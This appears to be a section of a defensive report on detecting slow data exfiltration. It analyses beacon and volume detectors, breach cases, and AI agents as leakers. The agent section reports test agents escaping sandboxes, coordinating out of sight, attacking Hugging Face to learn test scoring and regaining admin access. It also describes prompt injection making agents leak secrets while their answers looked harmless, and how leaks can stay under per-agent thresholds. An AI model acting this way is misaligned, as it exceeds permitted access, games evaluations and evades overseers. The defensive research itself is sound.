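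On average, 2.7% of the external hosts with periodic traffic were malicious, compared with 0.51% of the others. Hosts with periodic traffic were thus about five times as likely to be malicious, but 97% of them were still harmless. Periodic traffic was also so rare that about 93% of the malicious hosts in the daily counts didn't have it. A defender who looked only for periodic traffic would have missed those hosts, though many of them may have had nothing to do with leaks or beacons.

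The researchers then kept only the periodic hosts whose traffic resembled a pattern that had already triggered an intrusion alert. This left between 31 and 127 hosts a day, about one in eight of which was malicious. A leak with a unique pattern would be excluded, because no similar traffic would have triggered an alert.

### Looking for data theft in the frequency domain

Powell used timing to look for data theft itself. The data were two weeks of flow records from three machines at a US research laboratory: a workstation, an email gateway and a web server. Powell applied a Fourier transform to the byte counts of each exchange with a remote system, which breaks the series into cycles and gives the strength of each. An hourly upload, for example, produces a peak at a cycle of one hour. The transform also converts exchanges of any duration into the same number of values, so one detector can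 handle a five-minute exchange or a two-week one.

The method combines detectors trained only on normal traffic (one-class learning). One measures the balance between bytes sent and received, another the strength of the cycles, and a third how activity changes between blocks of several hours. The last two are useful mainly for catching leaks that the first misses.

To test them, Powell simulated four kinds of leak, combining regular or irregular timing with constant or varying sizes. There were 2,000 leaks of each kind, lasting between an hour and a month. The detectors were set to flag 2% of normal exchanges. The table shows the share of leaks that the other detectors caught among those the byte-balance detector missed.

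| Machine | Regular timing, constant size | Irregular timing, varying size |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 85% | 74% |
| Email gateway | 72% | 45% |
| Web server | 52% | 16% |

The workstation's result for irregular leaks rises to 80% if the receiving server's replies are constant in size. Under that assumption, the detectors together missed 6% of these leaks, compared with 33% for byte balance alone. Powell estimated that an earlier method, which mainly looks for large daily uploads, would have missed 97%. These totals depend on the range of leaks in the simulation, but they show that timing can reveal many leaks that volume doesn't.

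The 2% false alarm rate is a bigger obstacle than it looks. The workstation had 4,143 exchanges in the two weeks, so that rate would produce about 83 false alarms, or six a day. An organisation with 1,000 similar workstations would get about 6,000 a day. The rate was fairly stable, at around 2.5% in three later samples taken a month apart.

Detecting a leak by its timing also requires enough repetitions. The cycle detector missed almost all regular leaks with fewer than ten connections. A program that connects once a day makes 14 connections in two weeks, but the detector would need about ten weeks of records to collect ten from a program that connects once a week.

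The method did worst on the web server, partly because that server's normal traffic is already regular. For such machines, Powell suggests looking for data as it arrives, since an intruder often gathers files on one machine before sending them out. In a test, copying files of 25 MB or more to the web server stood out clearly from 12,000 normal exchanges with other internal machines. The test used whole files, so it doesn't show whether the method would detect data that arrived in small pieces.

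### Beacon detection in large networks

Beacon detectors for large networks combine timing with other evidence to reduce the number of alarms. In *BAYWATCH*, Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 30 billion web proxy events collected over five months from a company with over 130,000 devices. They used eight filtering steps to remove harmless beacons, such as update checks, and pick out cases for investigation.

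Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks*, show how far features other than timing can narrow the search for malicious domains. The two university networks they studied contacted more than 500,000 domain names a day. A test for periodic traffic removed about 97% of these, leaving more than 15,000. A machine learning model then ranked the remaining names using further features, such as their history, and passed about ten a day to analysts, which removed more than 99.9% of the rest. Over ten months, they found 1,387 malicious domains, of which 781 were unknown to VirusTotal at the time.

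Their system combines all contacts with a domain, across both universities, into one series, which revealed 43% more periodic domains a day than analysing a single network. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) also combines the traffic of all devices that contact an external host, on the assumption that a malware operator's server communicates with many infected machines. This approach doesn't help detect a leak from a single machine, because no other machine adds to the pattern.

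*MORTON* (Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues, 2020) classifies devices instead of destinations. It counts each device's DNS lookups in every hour of a week, leaving out well-known domains, and uses a neural network to examine the strength of the cycles in those counts. Counting by the hour hides small variations in timing, and adding up all of a device's lookups means the pattern still shows if malware rotates between several domains.

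In a test with simulated beacons, MORTON caught 77% of the infected devices while falsely flagging 1% of the clean ones. The researchers' own versions of BAYWATCH and another method never had false alarm rates below 14.4% and 3%, respectively. On a week of real traffic from two companies with 20,000 users, MORTON flagged 77 devices, and the researchers could link 62% of them to malicious domains. BAYWATCH flagged 365 device-domain pairs, of which 19% were confirmed. One of BAYWATCH's false alarms was an online tool for stock traders that made lookups every two minutes.

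These results show that analysts can narrow a very large network to a short list of suspicious destinations or devices. Nobody can tell what share of slow leaks would be on the list, because the number of leaks in the real traffic is unknown.

### Destinations that few others use

Destination rarity measures how many entities in an organisation contact a destination. A server used by 8,000 of 10,000 hosts probably belongs to a common service, while one used by a single host deserves more attention, especially if the contact is also persistent. Some rare destinations are harmless, such as a small supplier's website, the update server of a specialised program or an employee's personal site.

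Oprea, Li and colleagues, in *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data*, call a domain rare if no host in the organisation has contacted it before and only a few do so now. They combine rarity with regular timing, which is common in malware. Of 43 samples linked to the hacking group APT1, 39 contacted their controllers at fairly regular intervals. When their system finds a suspicious domain, it searches for other rare domains that the same hosts contacted around the same time.

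The system flagged 375 domains in two months of web proxy logs from a large company. The researchers and the company's analysts judged 289 of them, or 77%, to be malicious or suspicious, and 98 of these were new to both VirusTotal and the company.

Because the system updates its history every day, a destination counts as new only on the day it first appears. If the detector doesn't flag it then, newness won't help detect the leak in the months that follow. The number of hosts that use the destination remains informative for as long as the leak runs, so a detector for slow leaks should measure it separately from newness.

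### MITRE's detection strategy

MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Data Transfer Size Limits and Chunked Exfiltration* (DET0213, published 21 October 2025) gives defenders guidance on using regularity to detect exfiltration. MITRE is a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. The strategy describes one pattern for each of three operating systems and lists the settings that defenders have to choose.

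| System | Pattern | Settings left to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | A program sends packets of uniform size at a consistent interval | Smallest repeated size that counts, such as 512 or 1,024 bytes; period over which to look for repeats; ports of known services |
| Linux | A program that doesn't normally use the network sends similar amounts at even intervals | Programs expected to use the network; permitted variation in size, such as ±5%; number of transfers per minute or hour that is abnormal |
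| macOS | A background job or unexpected user repeatedly sends fixed amounts | Whether the job runs as a user or with system privileges; typical transfer size; protocols that are unusual for the destination |

The strategy gives no detection rate or false alarm rate, and both would depend on these settings. It gives examples for a few sizes but none for the period over which to look for repeats, which determines how slow a leak the rule can catch. The frequency setting suits faster leaks, since a program that makes one transfer a day averages only 0.04 an hour. A defender looking for slow leaks would have to count over days or weeks.

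Unlike the network studies, MITRE's strategy combines flow records with logs from the computer itself, which can show which program made a connection. This helps to separate a known backup program from an unknown one that sends data on the same schedule. However, all three of its patterns require transfers of similar size, so the strategy doesn't cover a leak whose transfer sizes vary widely.

### When the destination is a normal one

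These signals are least useful when data leaves through a service the host already uses. Powell considers this typical, because a well-known cloud or file-sharing service is unlikely to raise suspicion.

Suppose a workstation uploads files to a storage service every working day, as most of its peers do. If it also leaks 5 MB a day to someone else's account at that service, the leak makes the destination neither rarer nor more persistent. Regular timing may not stand out either. *Characterising Dependency in Computer Networks using Spectral Coherence* (2017) cites earlier research that found a strong cycle of about 57 seconds in devices' connections to Dropbox. That leaves the volume baseline for this host and destination. With σ = 20 MB a day, k = 4 and a 30-day window, the lowest leak rate it can detect is about 15 MB a day, three times the actual rate.

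Many detectors would not examine a leak to a popular domain. Daihes and colleagues exclude the 500,000 most popular domains, as well as any domain that at least 3% of an organisation's devices contact. This prevents many false alarms from software updates, but it also misses any leak to those domains.

The published detection rates don't cover a leak mixed into a host's existing traffic with the same destination, where ordinary uploads would partly hide its timing. Powell simulated each leak as a separate exchange, and the simulated beacons in the MORTON test used domain names that appeared nowhere else in the data.

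These signals work only if the leak differs from the entity's ordinary traffic and the detector can tell which transfers belong together. Powell acknowledges that a determined attacker who studies a machine's normal traffic can make theft look normal. Timing is also less informative for entities with no steady rhythm, such as AI agents.

If the logs identify the program or the account at the storage service, the detector can restore some of the contrast between the leak and normal traffic by keeping a separate baseline for each. The 5 MB a day in the example would then appear as daily uploads to an account that no other host uses, so both its persistence and its rarity would be suspicious. The operator has to get these details from the computer or the storage service, since network records rarely contain them.

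## How long would real payloads take to leak, and how fast have real thefts been?

Dividing a payload's size by a daily detection limit gives the number of days needed to leak all of it at that rate. A defender has that long to find the leak another way or end the sender's access.

### Four payloads and three limits

Stolen data varies widely in size. A file with a 4,096-bit RSA private key, which a server can use to prove its identity, takes up about 3 kB. Ordinary compression programs shrink English text to between a third and a quarter of its size, so 1 MB of compressed text holds roughly 600,000 words, or more than 1,000 pages. The source code of a large software product could take up 100 MB, and the complete Linux kernel source compresses to around 140 MB. A 10 GB compressed database can hold 100 bytes of data on each of 100 million people.

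Two of the limits in the table are for DNS lookups. The limit of 4 kB a day per client and domain comes from the compression method of Paxson and colleagues. The limit of 60 kB a day per domain (0.7 bytes per second) comes from ibHH, the detector in *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*. The third limit, 73 MB a day, is for a 30-day volume baseline on the noisy host with σ = 100 MB.

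| Payload | At 4 kB a day | At 60 kB a day | At 73 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key, 3 kB | 18 hours | 72 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Text, 1 MB | 250 days | 17 days | 20 minutes |
| Source code, 100 MB | 68 years | 4.6 years | 33 hours |
| Database, 10 GB | 6,800 years | 460 years | 137 days |

The private key would leak within a day at any of these limits, and some secrets are much smaller. The secret part of a common type of elliptic-curve key is only 32 bytes, so even the leak of one bit a day that Paxson and colleagues describe would deliver it in 256 days, unless the organisation replaced the key first. Volume limits protect bulk data much better. The database would take centuries to leak through DNS at either limit, and a terabyte of AI model weights would take about 37 years even at 73 MB a day.

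The column for 60 kB a day is optimistic, because at that threshold ibHH falsely flagged 1% of hosts on its training day. The researchers also tried a threshold of 15 bytes per second, which produced about 80 alerts in a week across 753 organisations, a rate they considered acceptable for many organisations. That threshold permits 1.3 MB a day, so the 1 MB of text would leave in 19 hours instead of 17 days, and the source code in 77 days instead of 4.6 years.

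### Which assumption matters most

The table assumes that the sender uses one channel, sends steadily, compresses the data first and keeps its access until the end. The single-channel assumption affects the answer most.

A host that can make DNS lookups can usually also upload to websites. If a 4 kB limit covers its lookups and a 73 MB limit covers everything else, an attacker can send out the source code in 33 hours, instead of the 68 years it would take through DNS alone. A strict DNS limit therefore slows a theft only if the host's other routes are closed or have similarly strict limits.

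Spreading a leak over several pairs of clients and domains also shortens the time. With 100 pairs, each at the 4 kB limit, the source code would leak in 250 days.

The other assumptions matter less. Without compression, text or source code would take perhaps three to five times as long to leak. A program that runs for only eight hours a day and can't exceed the permitted rate during those hours would take three times as long.

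A volume limit gives the defender no time if the payload is smaller than the amount one window allows. The 30-day baseline permits 2.2 GB above the average in each window, and a one-day window on the same host permits 400 MB. The host could therefore send all 100 MB of source code in a minute without crossing either threshold on an average day. The table's 33 hours is how long the transfer takes at the average permitted rate, but the sender doesn't have to go that slowly.

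For large payloads, the table overstates how easily a leak escapes detection. A leak at 73 MB a day has an even chance of raising an alarm in each 30-day window, so its chance of getting through four windows is only about 6%. To have an even chance of moving the whole database unnoticed, the leak would have to slow to about 50 MB a day and take around 200 days. A CUSUM tuned to the leak's rate would do even better, limiting the average loss on this host to about 8 GB.

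The time needed also depends on the host's traffic. On the quiet host with σ = 1 MB, the same 30-day baseline has a limit of 0.73 MB a day, and the database would take 37 years to leak. On the noisy host with long-range dependence of H = 0.8, the limit is 203 MB a day, and the leak would take 49 days.

If access ends early, the thief gets only part of the payload. After 30 days at the three limits, the thief would have 120 kB, 1.8 MB or 2.2 GB. A fifth of a database still contains millions of usable records, but the same share of an encrypted archive may be worthless.

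### Home Depot, 2014

In September 2014 the American retailer Home Depot announced that criminals had stolen an estimated 56 million payment card numbers since April. According to Krebs on Security (2014), this was the largest retail card breach on record. Home Depot (2014) later reported that the criminals had entered the network with a supplier's user name and password, gained additional rights, and installed custom-built malware on self-checkout systems in the US and Canada. They also took separate files containing about 53 million email addresses.

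The company didn't publish the volume in bytes, but the card data can't have been very large. The part of a magnetic stripe that shops usually read for a payment stores up to 40 characters. For 56 million cards, that is at most 2.2 GB, or about 12 MB a day over six months. If the malware was spread evenly over roughly 2,000 stores, each store leaked about 6 kB a day.

A volume baseline for any one store could not have detected 6 kB a day. Whether a DNS detector would have caught it depends on how the data left, which is not in Home Depot's findings. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* attributes the theft to FrameworkPOS, malware that put each card's data into a DNS lookup under a single domain. Card numbers suit this method because each one is short and useful on its own. The paper lists nine malware families from 2011 to 2017 that sent data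 in DNS lookups, three of which targeted payment systems.

If that account is right, the leak would have been much easier to detect by measuring traffic per domain than per store. The domain would have received about 140 bytes per second from all the stores together, 200 times ibHH's lowest threshold. That rate also exceeds the threshold of 65 bytes per second, at which ibHH falsely flagged 0.01% of hosts, but not the strictest threshold of 275. A detector that examined each store separately would have had to find a leak only slightly above the 4 kB limit.

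There is no record of a detector at Home Depot raising the alarm. Krebs on Security made the breach public on 2 September, and the company began investigating reports of a breach in early September, according to eWeek's *Home Depot Security Breach Affects 56M Credit Card Holders* (2014). By then the malware had been collecting card data for about five months. Home Depot's security partners said the malware had not appeared in any earlier attack and was designed to evade antivirus software.

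### Equifax, 2017

*Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined how hackers stole the personal data of nearly 150 million people from the databases of Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records on consumers. The attackers removed the data in small increments over ordinary encrypted web connections, and the attack lasted about 76 days. Equifax had a monitoring device, but it wasn't working.

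Before the theft, the attackers sent 9,000 queries to 48 databases and found unencrypted personal data 265 times, according to a separate congressional investigation quoted in Sectigo's *Equifax Data Breach Revealed to Be Due to Unknown Certificate Expiration*. Each successful query therefore covered more than half a million people on average.

Equifax had a device that decrypted network traffic for inspection, but its digital certificate had expired, so the traffic passed uninspected. The congressional report says the device had been inactive for 19 months, while the GAO says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. Equifax noticed suspicious traffic immediately after installing a new certificate on 29 July 2017.

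Counting bytes doesn't require decryption, so flow records could still have supported a volume baseline. If the attackers took 100 bytes per person, the total would be about 15 GB, or 195 MB a day. On the noisy host with σ = 100 MB, a leak at that rate would cross the 30-day threshold after about 11 days. However, the attackers got in through a consumer web portal, and that server's traffic could have varied much more. Compression would also have made the leak smaller.

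The Equifax theft was slow compared with a bulk copy, but the company found it as soon as the inspection device worked again, so we can infer little from it about the smallest leak the company's monitoring could have detected. Checking that every sensor was still producing records would have helped more than lowering an alert threshold.

### RUAG, 2014 to 2016

The best public measurements of a long theft come from RUAG, a Swiss defence company. *APT Case RUAG* (2016), a technical report by GovCERT.ch, the Swiss government's computer emergency team, uses the company's proxy logs to reconstruct how much data the attackers sent out each day. The total was about 23 GB, most of it compressed. That figure includes some files the attackers sent more than once and the malware's routine messages to its controllers.

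The attackers infected many machines but let only a few of them contact the internet. The others passed stolen data to these machines over the internal network, so a per-host egress baseline would have shown nothing unusual on most of the infected machines. The data left as ordinary web uploads to legitimate websites that the attackers had hacked, so a list of known malicious sites would have been little help.

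Over the 16 months from September 2014 to December 2015, 23 GB averages about 47 MB a day, which is below the 73 MB limit of the 30-day baseline on a noisy host. But the attackers sent little during the first eight months, while they were exploring the network, and were most active in the last four. On some days they sent nearly 1 GB, more than twice the 400 MB at which a one-day window would raise an alarm on the noisy host. This uneven pace made the theft easier to detect than a steady leak of the same size.

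RUAG still didn't find the attack through traffic volume. GovCERT.ch reports that the discovery came from organisations sharing information about attacks. Gaps in the logs would also have made a baseline hard to build. Infosecurity Magazine's *Swiss Attack Conducted by Patient and Sophisticated Hackers* notes that a proxy did not record the addresses of internal machines, which prevented an in-depth search. Without those addresses, a detector could have kept a baseline for each destination, but not for each internal machine.

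The earliest logs, from September 2014, already contained traffic to the attackers' servers, so nobody knows when the intrusion started. GovCERT.ch also warns that it may not have identified every server the attackers used. The reported duration and volume could therefore both be too low. GovCERT.ch recommends keeping proxy and DNS logs for at least two years, twice the retention period M-26-14 now sets for US agencies.

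### Linwei Ding and Google, 2022 to 2023

The slowest of the four thefts, measured in bytes, was probably that by Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer with a valid login and access to confidential information about the company's AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the first indictment, which alleges that he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal Google Cloud account, starting on 21 May 2022 and continuing periodically until 2 May 2023. A later indictment, described in the department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, raised the number to more than 1,000.

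A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence showed that he had taken more than 2,000 pages. In August 2026 the judge overturned part of the conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge acquitted him of economic espionage but upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

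The documents give pages and files instead of bytes. As compressed plain text, 2,000 pages would be less than 2 MB, or about 5 kB a day over the 346 days. As PDFs at 100 kB a page, they would be 200 MB, or less than 0.6 MB a day. On the workstation from the earlier examples, with σ = 40 MB a day, the smallest leak that a 30-day baseline with k = 4 can detect is about 29 MB a day, at least 50 times the rate of Ding's uploads.

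The destination wouldn't have stood out either, since traffic from Google's network to Google's own cloud service is routine. Google had data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material in outgoing files. The first indictment alleges that Ding evaded it by copying the material into a notes program and uploading it as PDFs.

According to the indictment, Google searched his network history in late December 2023, just after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company, and discovered the year of uploads. The records were good enough to reconstruct the theft, but nobody had a reason to examine them for more than seven months after the last of those uploads.

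Law360 reported that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If the valuable material is documents, an insider therefore doesn't need much skill to stay below a volume baseline for a year.

### The four thefts side by side

| | Home Depot | Equifax | RUAG | Ding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 5 to 6 months | 76 days | At least 16 months | About 11 months |
| Volume | At most 2.2 GB of card data (estimate) | About 15 GB before compression (estimate) | About 23 GB, mostly compressed | 2 to 200 MB (estimate) |
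| Average per day | 12 MB, or 6 kB per store | 195 MB | 47 MB, with peaks near 1 GB | 5 kB to 0.6 MB |
| Known monitoring | Antivirus software | Traffic inspection, inactive | Proxy logs | Data loss prevention |
| How it came to light | Outside reports of a breach | New certificate for the inspection device | Information shared between organisations | Search of the employee's activity |

All four thefts lasted for months, but their daily averages differ by a factor of up to 40,000, so duration alone is a poor guide to whether a volume baseline could have helped. A baseline might have caught the busiest days at RUAG, and the Equifax theft if the server's traffic was regular. Only a detector that combined all the stores' traffic by destination could have caught the card data theft, and no volume baseline with a tolerable false alarm rate would have caught Ding's.

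None of the four thefts was discovered through a volume alarm. That doesn't prove that volume baselines fail in general, because a theft that an alarm stops early rarely leads to a congressional report or a trial.

### Most known intruders move faster

Unit 42, the team at the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates break-ins for clients, reported in its *Global Incident Response Report 2025* that in a quarter of 2024 cases attackers had taken data within five hours of breaking in. In nearly a fifth, it took them less than an hour.

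*M-Trends 2025*, a report from Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, put the median dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery, at 11 days for 2024. A leak running for all 11 days at the limits in the payload table would release 44 kB, 660 kB or 0.8 GB. The private key would leak at every limit, but the source code only at the highest. In that time, even a fairly loose volume limit would protect most of a large database.

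A theft that takes hours needs a different detector from one that takes months. An intruder who copies 10 GB in five hours averages about 560 kB per second and crosses the noisy host's one-day threshold of 400 MB after 12 minutes. But a detector that checks each day's total at midnight may report the theft long after the intruder has finished. Splunk's fixed rule of roughly 1 GB in two minutes wouldn't raise an alarm, because the intruder copies only 67 MB in that time. A detector would need a learned threshold and a window of minutes to stop such a theft.

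Time to exfiltration measures how soon after a break-in an attacker first takes data, not how long the theft lasts. An intruder who sends the first file after 50 minutes and the last one a year later counts as fast. Dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery, is more informative for slow leaks because a leak that ends at discovery can't have lasted longer than that.

Thieves also have reasons to hurry. Their access can end whenever a user changes a password or an administrator reinstalls a machine. Criminals who demand a ransom plan to reveal themselves, so they only have to stay hidden until they have their copy. Thieves also usually don't know the victim's detection limit, so they can't calculate how slowly they would have to send. Spies, such as those who breached RUAG, and insiders, such as Ding, have more reason to be patient.

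### The leaks that nobody counts

Statistics on known incidents leave out undiscovered thefts. Slow thefts are harder to discover, so they probably make up a larger share of all thefts than of known ones. The size of this bias depends on detection rates that nobody has measured.

The share of slow thefts in an investigator's files can differ greatly from their true share, depending on how often victims discover each kind. Suppose that 10% of the thefts in the files were slow, and that victims eventually discover 90% of fast thefts. The true share of slow thefts would be 10% if victims also discovered 90% of slow ones, 50% if they discovered only 10%, and 91% if they discovered 1%.

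The way victims learn of an attack adds to the bias. In Mandiant's cases for 2024, 57% of organisations first heard about the intrusion from someone outside. In 14% of all cases, the attackers themselves told the victim, typically through a ransom note. Card theft can also come to light when criminals use the stolen numbers, because banks can trace the fraud back to a shop. A spy who copies design documents sends no ransom note and commits no card fraud, so the victim lacks one of the most common ways of discovering a theft.

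Recent statistics also miss leaks that haven't been discovered yet. Google discovered Ding's uploads about 19 months after they began, so a count of known thefts at the end of 2022 would have left them out. The recorded duration of a known intrusion is too short if old logs are missing, as they were at RUAG.

Researchers can estimate how common slow leaks are more directly by searching ordinary traffic for them. They have done this for DNS, and neither Paxson and colleagues' search nor the test of ibHH on 753 organisations found a confirmed theft.

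These searches suggest that DNS leaks of more than a few kilobytes or several hundred kilobytes a day, depending on the study, are not common in such networks. They can't rule out smaller leaks, leaks to allowlisted domains, or leaks through web uploads, the method used to steal data from RUAG and Google.

An organisation could estimate what share of its hosts are leaking by auditing a random sample, whether or not those hosts had raised an alarm. For each host, an analyst would have to account for all the data it had sent over several months. If a sample of 300 hosts contained no leak, the organisation could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its hosts were leaking, provided the audit would have caught every leak. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 was leaking, it would have to audit about 30,000 hosts and find no leak.

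## What changes when the sender is an AI agent?

The lowest detectable rate, kσ/√W, depends only on the traffic, so the formula is the same for an AI agent as for an employee or malware. But an agent changes the values that go into it. The agent's traffic varies with its task, which raises σ. It may be one of thousands of copies, each with its own threshold, and it may run for only a day or two, far less than a 30-day window. It may also learn that a limit exists and adjust to it.

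### Two sets of incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws by running tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents could install software through a shared package server, and some used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test scored their answers.

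The attack was fast, and the agents moved data in bulk. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on 11 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a 16 MB archive that one agent uploaded in five parts and a 731 MB file that another downloaded. A control program that the agents installed on Hugging Face's machines fetched new commands every five seconds. That is regular enough for a beacon detector to catch, but the detector might well ignore it because the commands came from Hugging Face's own public site.

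In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one incident, the model downloaded a company's user data in bulk. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents.

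Neither investigation shows slow, paced leaking. The agents had little reason for it, since they were trying to pass a test before their time ran out.

The investigations also weren't designed to find a slow leak. Nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from a single week. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as severe. But if a leak were spread across many runs, a few bytes in each, every transcript could look harmless on its own.

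No egress volume alarm exposed either set of incidents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes detection to an AI-assisted system that correlated signals from different security records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. A monitoring tool had flagged agents scanning the research network on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. Its first search missed one from January 2026, which was found only in August.

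### Leaks that the agent's answer doesn't show

An agent can also leak data because someone else planned the leak. A web page can contain instructions aimed at the model, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses network traffic to measure how often this happens. In 480 runs, an agent built on a small open-weight model was asked to summarise web pages that each told it to send private data to a server the researchers controlled.

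The agent contacted the server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs, its answer to the user looked harmless, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks. A proxy log would have recorded the requests.

In half the runs, the page told the agent to send the data in four pieces. This reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained private data from 97% to 26%. It also made the attack less reliable, and the agent contacted the server in 77% of runs instead of 99%. A longer set of instructions gives a small model more chances to make a mistake.

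These leaks were far too small for a volume baseline to detect, since an access key is only tens of bytes long. All the pieces left within one run, so the experiment doesn't cover leaks that last for days. The setup favoured the attacker, because the private data was in plain view of the model and the agent had almost no safety instructions. When the researchers added a warning to the agent's instructions, the leak rate in one configuration fell from 100% to 67%. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak in 30 runs, but the attacker's server was clearly not on the list.

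In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues report this as a false positive rate of zero, but it isn't a detector's false alarm rate, because a detector isn't given the attacker's address in advance and has to pick it out from all the addresses an agent contacts.

### Traffic that changes with the task

An operator can give the same agent a different job every day, and each job may need different connections. In OpenAI's research environment, some workloads were meant to run without internet access or tools, while others needed a browser or software packages.

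Suppose an agent edits code four days out of five, sending 5 MB each day, and sends 500 MB on the fifth, when it publishes a dataset. Its average is 104 MB a day, with a σ of 198 MB. With k = 4, the one-day threshold is about 896 MB, so the agent could leak nearly 900 MB on an editing day without raising an alarm. If the operator keeps a separate baseline for each kind of task, and editing days have a σ of 1 MB, the threshold on those days falls to 9 MB.

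The task label has to come from the system that assigns the work, because an agent that labelled its own tasks could choose the label with the looser threshold. Each kind of task also needs enough history to estimate σ. After three sessions, the average is usable, but the estimate of σ is still very uncertain. A new kind of task has no history.

An agent's traffic to its own model can also hide a leak. Many agents send their working text to a model at an outside provider at every step. An agent that sends 400 kB at each of 200 steps a day uploads 80 MB a day, and the amount varies with the difficulty of the task. The operator can measure this traffic separately to keep it out of the main baseline.

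The easiest agent to monitor is one that needs no outside connections. Its baseline is zero, so the first outbound packet can raise an alarm without any learning period. Anthropic's tests should have been like this. A rule that flagged any connection from the sandbox to the internet could have caught all seven runs at the first connection.

An operator may not know which traffic on an employee's computer comes from an AI agent. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested ways to detect agents on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents and a set of ordinary programs. Some of the ordinary programs were twins that behaved like the agents but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two rules that considered only behaviour flagged every twin. The researchers' own detector, which also uses the identity of the remote service, flagged none. It found every agent in most runs,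 but only about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently. Traffic from an unidentified agent becomes part of the host's baseline and makes it noisier.

### Limits per agent and limits on the fleet

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a σ of 20 MB a day, and every agent leaks 3 MB a day, for a total of 3 GB a day. With k = 4, each agent's one-day threshold is 80 MB above its average. Even with a 30-day window, on average fewer than one of the 1,000 agents would cross its own threshold.

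A baseline for the whole fleet would probably catch this leak on the first day. If the agents' traffic is independent, the fleet's daily total has a standard deviation of 20√1,000, or about 630 MB, and its threshold is about 2.5 GB above the average. A 3 GB leak has a 77% chance of crossing that threshold each day. Summing traffic across N agents improves sensitivity to a shared leak by a factor of √N, just as summing across N independent days does for one host.

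However, agents in a fleet often work on similar tasks at the same time, so their traffic tends to rise and fall together. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents, the fleet's threshold in the example rises from 2.5 GB to about 25 GB above the average, and the 3 GB leak would be hard to find with either a fleet baseline or per-agent baselines. A fleet baseline is also poor at catching a single leaking agent. An extra 100 MB from one agent exceeds that agent's own threshold but hardly changes the fleet's total, so an operator needs both kinds of baseline.

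The OpenAI incident shows how much the rate per agent can differ from the rate for the whole fleet. METR counted about 1.1 million entries on the agents' main message board up to 13 July, most of them pieces of files. Spread evenly over 1,200 agents and five days, that is fewer than 8 entries an hour per agent, but more than 9,000 an hour for the fleet. If each entry took one connection, the average agent would have stayed well within a limit of 100 connections an hour. The real traffic was uneven, and some files took hundreds of entries, so such a limit might have caught the busiest agents.

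Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had seen the fleet's combined activity cause an outage. Sustained heavy use by agents knocked out the shared package server on 4 July. An alert followed the next day, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to the server.

Per-agent limits also require the operator to know which agent sent what. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package server, so a log organised by credential would have combined their traffic. When agents reached the internet through that server, records at the edge of the network would have shown the server as the sender. With only those records, an operator can measure the fleet's total traffic but can't divide it among the agents.

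### Sessions that end before the leak does

Anthropic's longest run had about 34 hours of active work. In that time, an agent would leak 5.7 kB, 85 kB or 103 MB at the three limits used earlier to estimate leak times. A session of that length is too short to leak 1 MB of text through a DNS channel with a strict limit, but long enough to leak 100 MB of source code through a noisy host's ordinary web traffic.

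Short sessions also make detection harder. If the detector treats every session as a new entity, it can't add up traffic across sessions, and a CUSUM restarts from zero each time. The operator has to keep the total for something that outlasts the session, such as the project, the account or the destination.

When agents leak data over several weeks, later ones need to know what earlier ones have sent, unless the receiver keeps track. The OpenAI agents passed on work in this way. About ten hours after the main message board began, the agent that had started it gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and more time left. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

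OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July, which erased the messages stored on it, but agents had set up new boards by the evening of 8 July. OpenAI notes that the main model involved had been in training while an earlier board was in use, and that its training had encouraged persistence and collaboration.

These examples show that agents can continue each other's work over days, but they don't show a steady transfer that lasts for months. The attack on Hugging Face faded after many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

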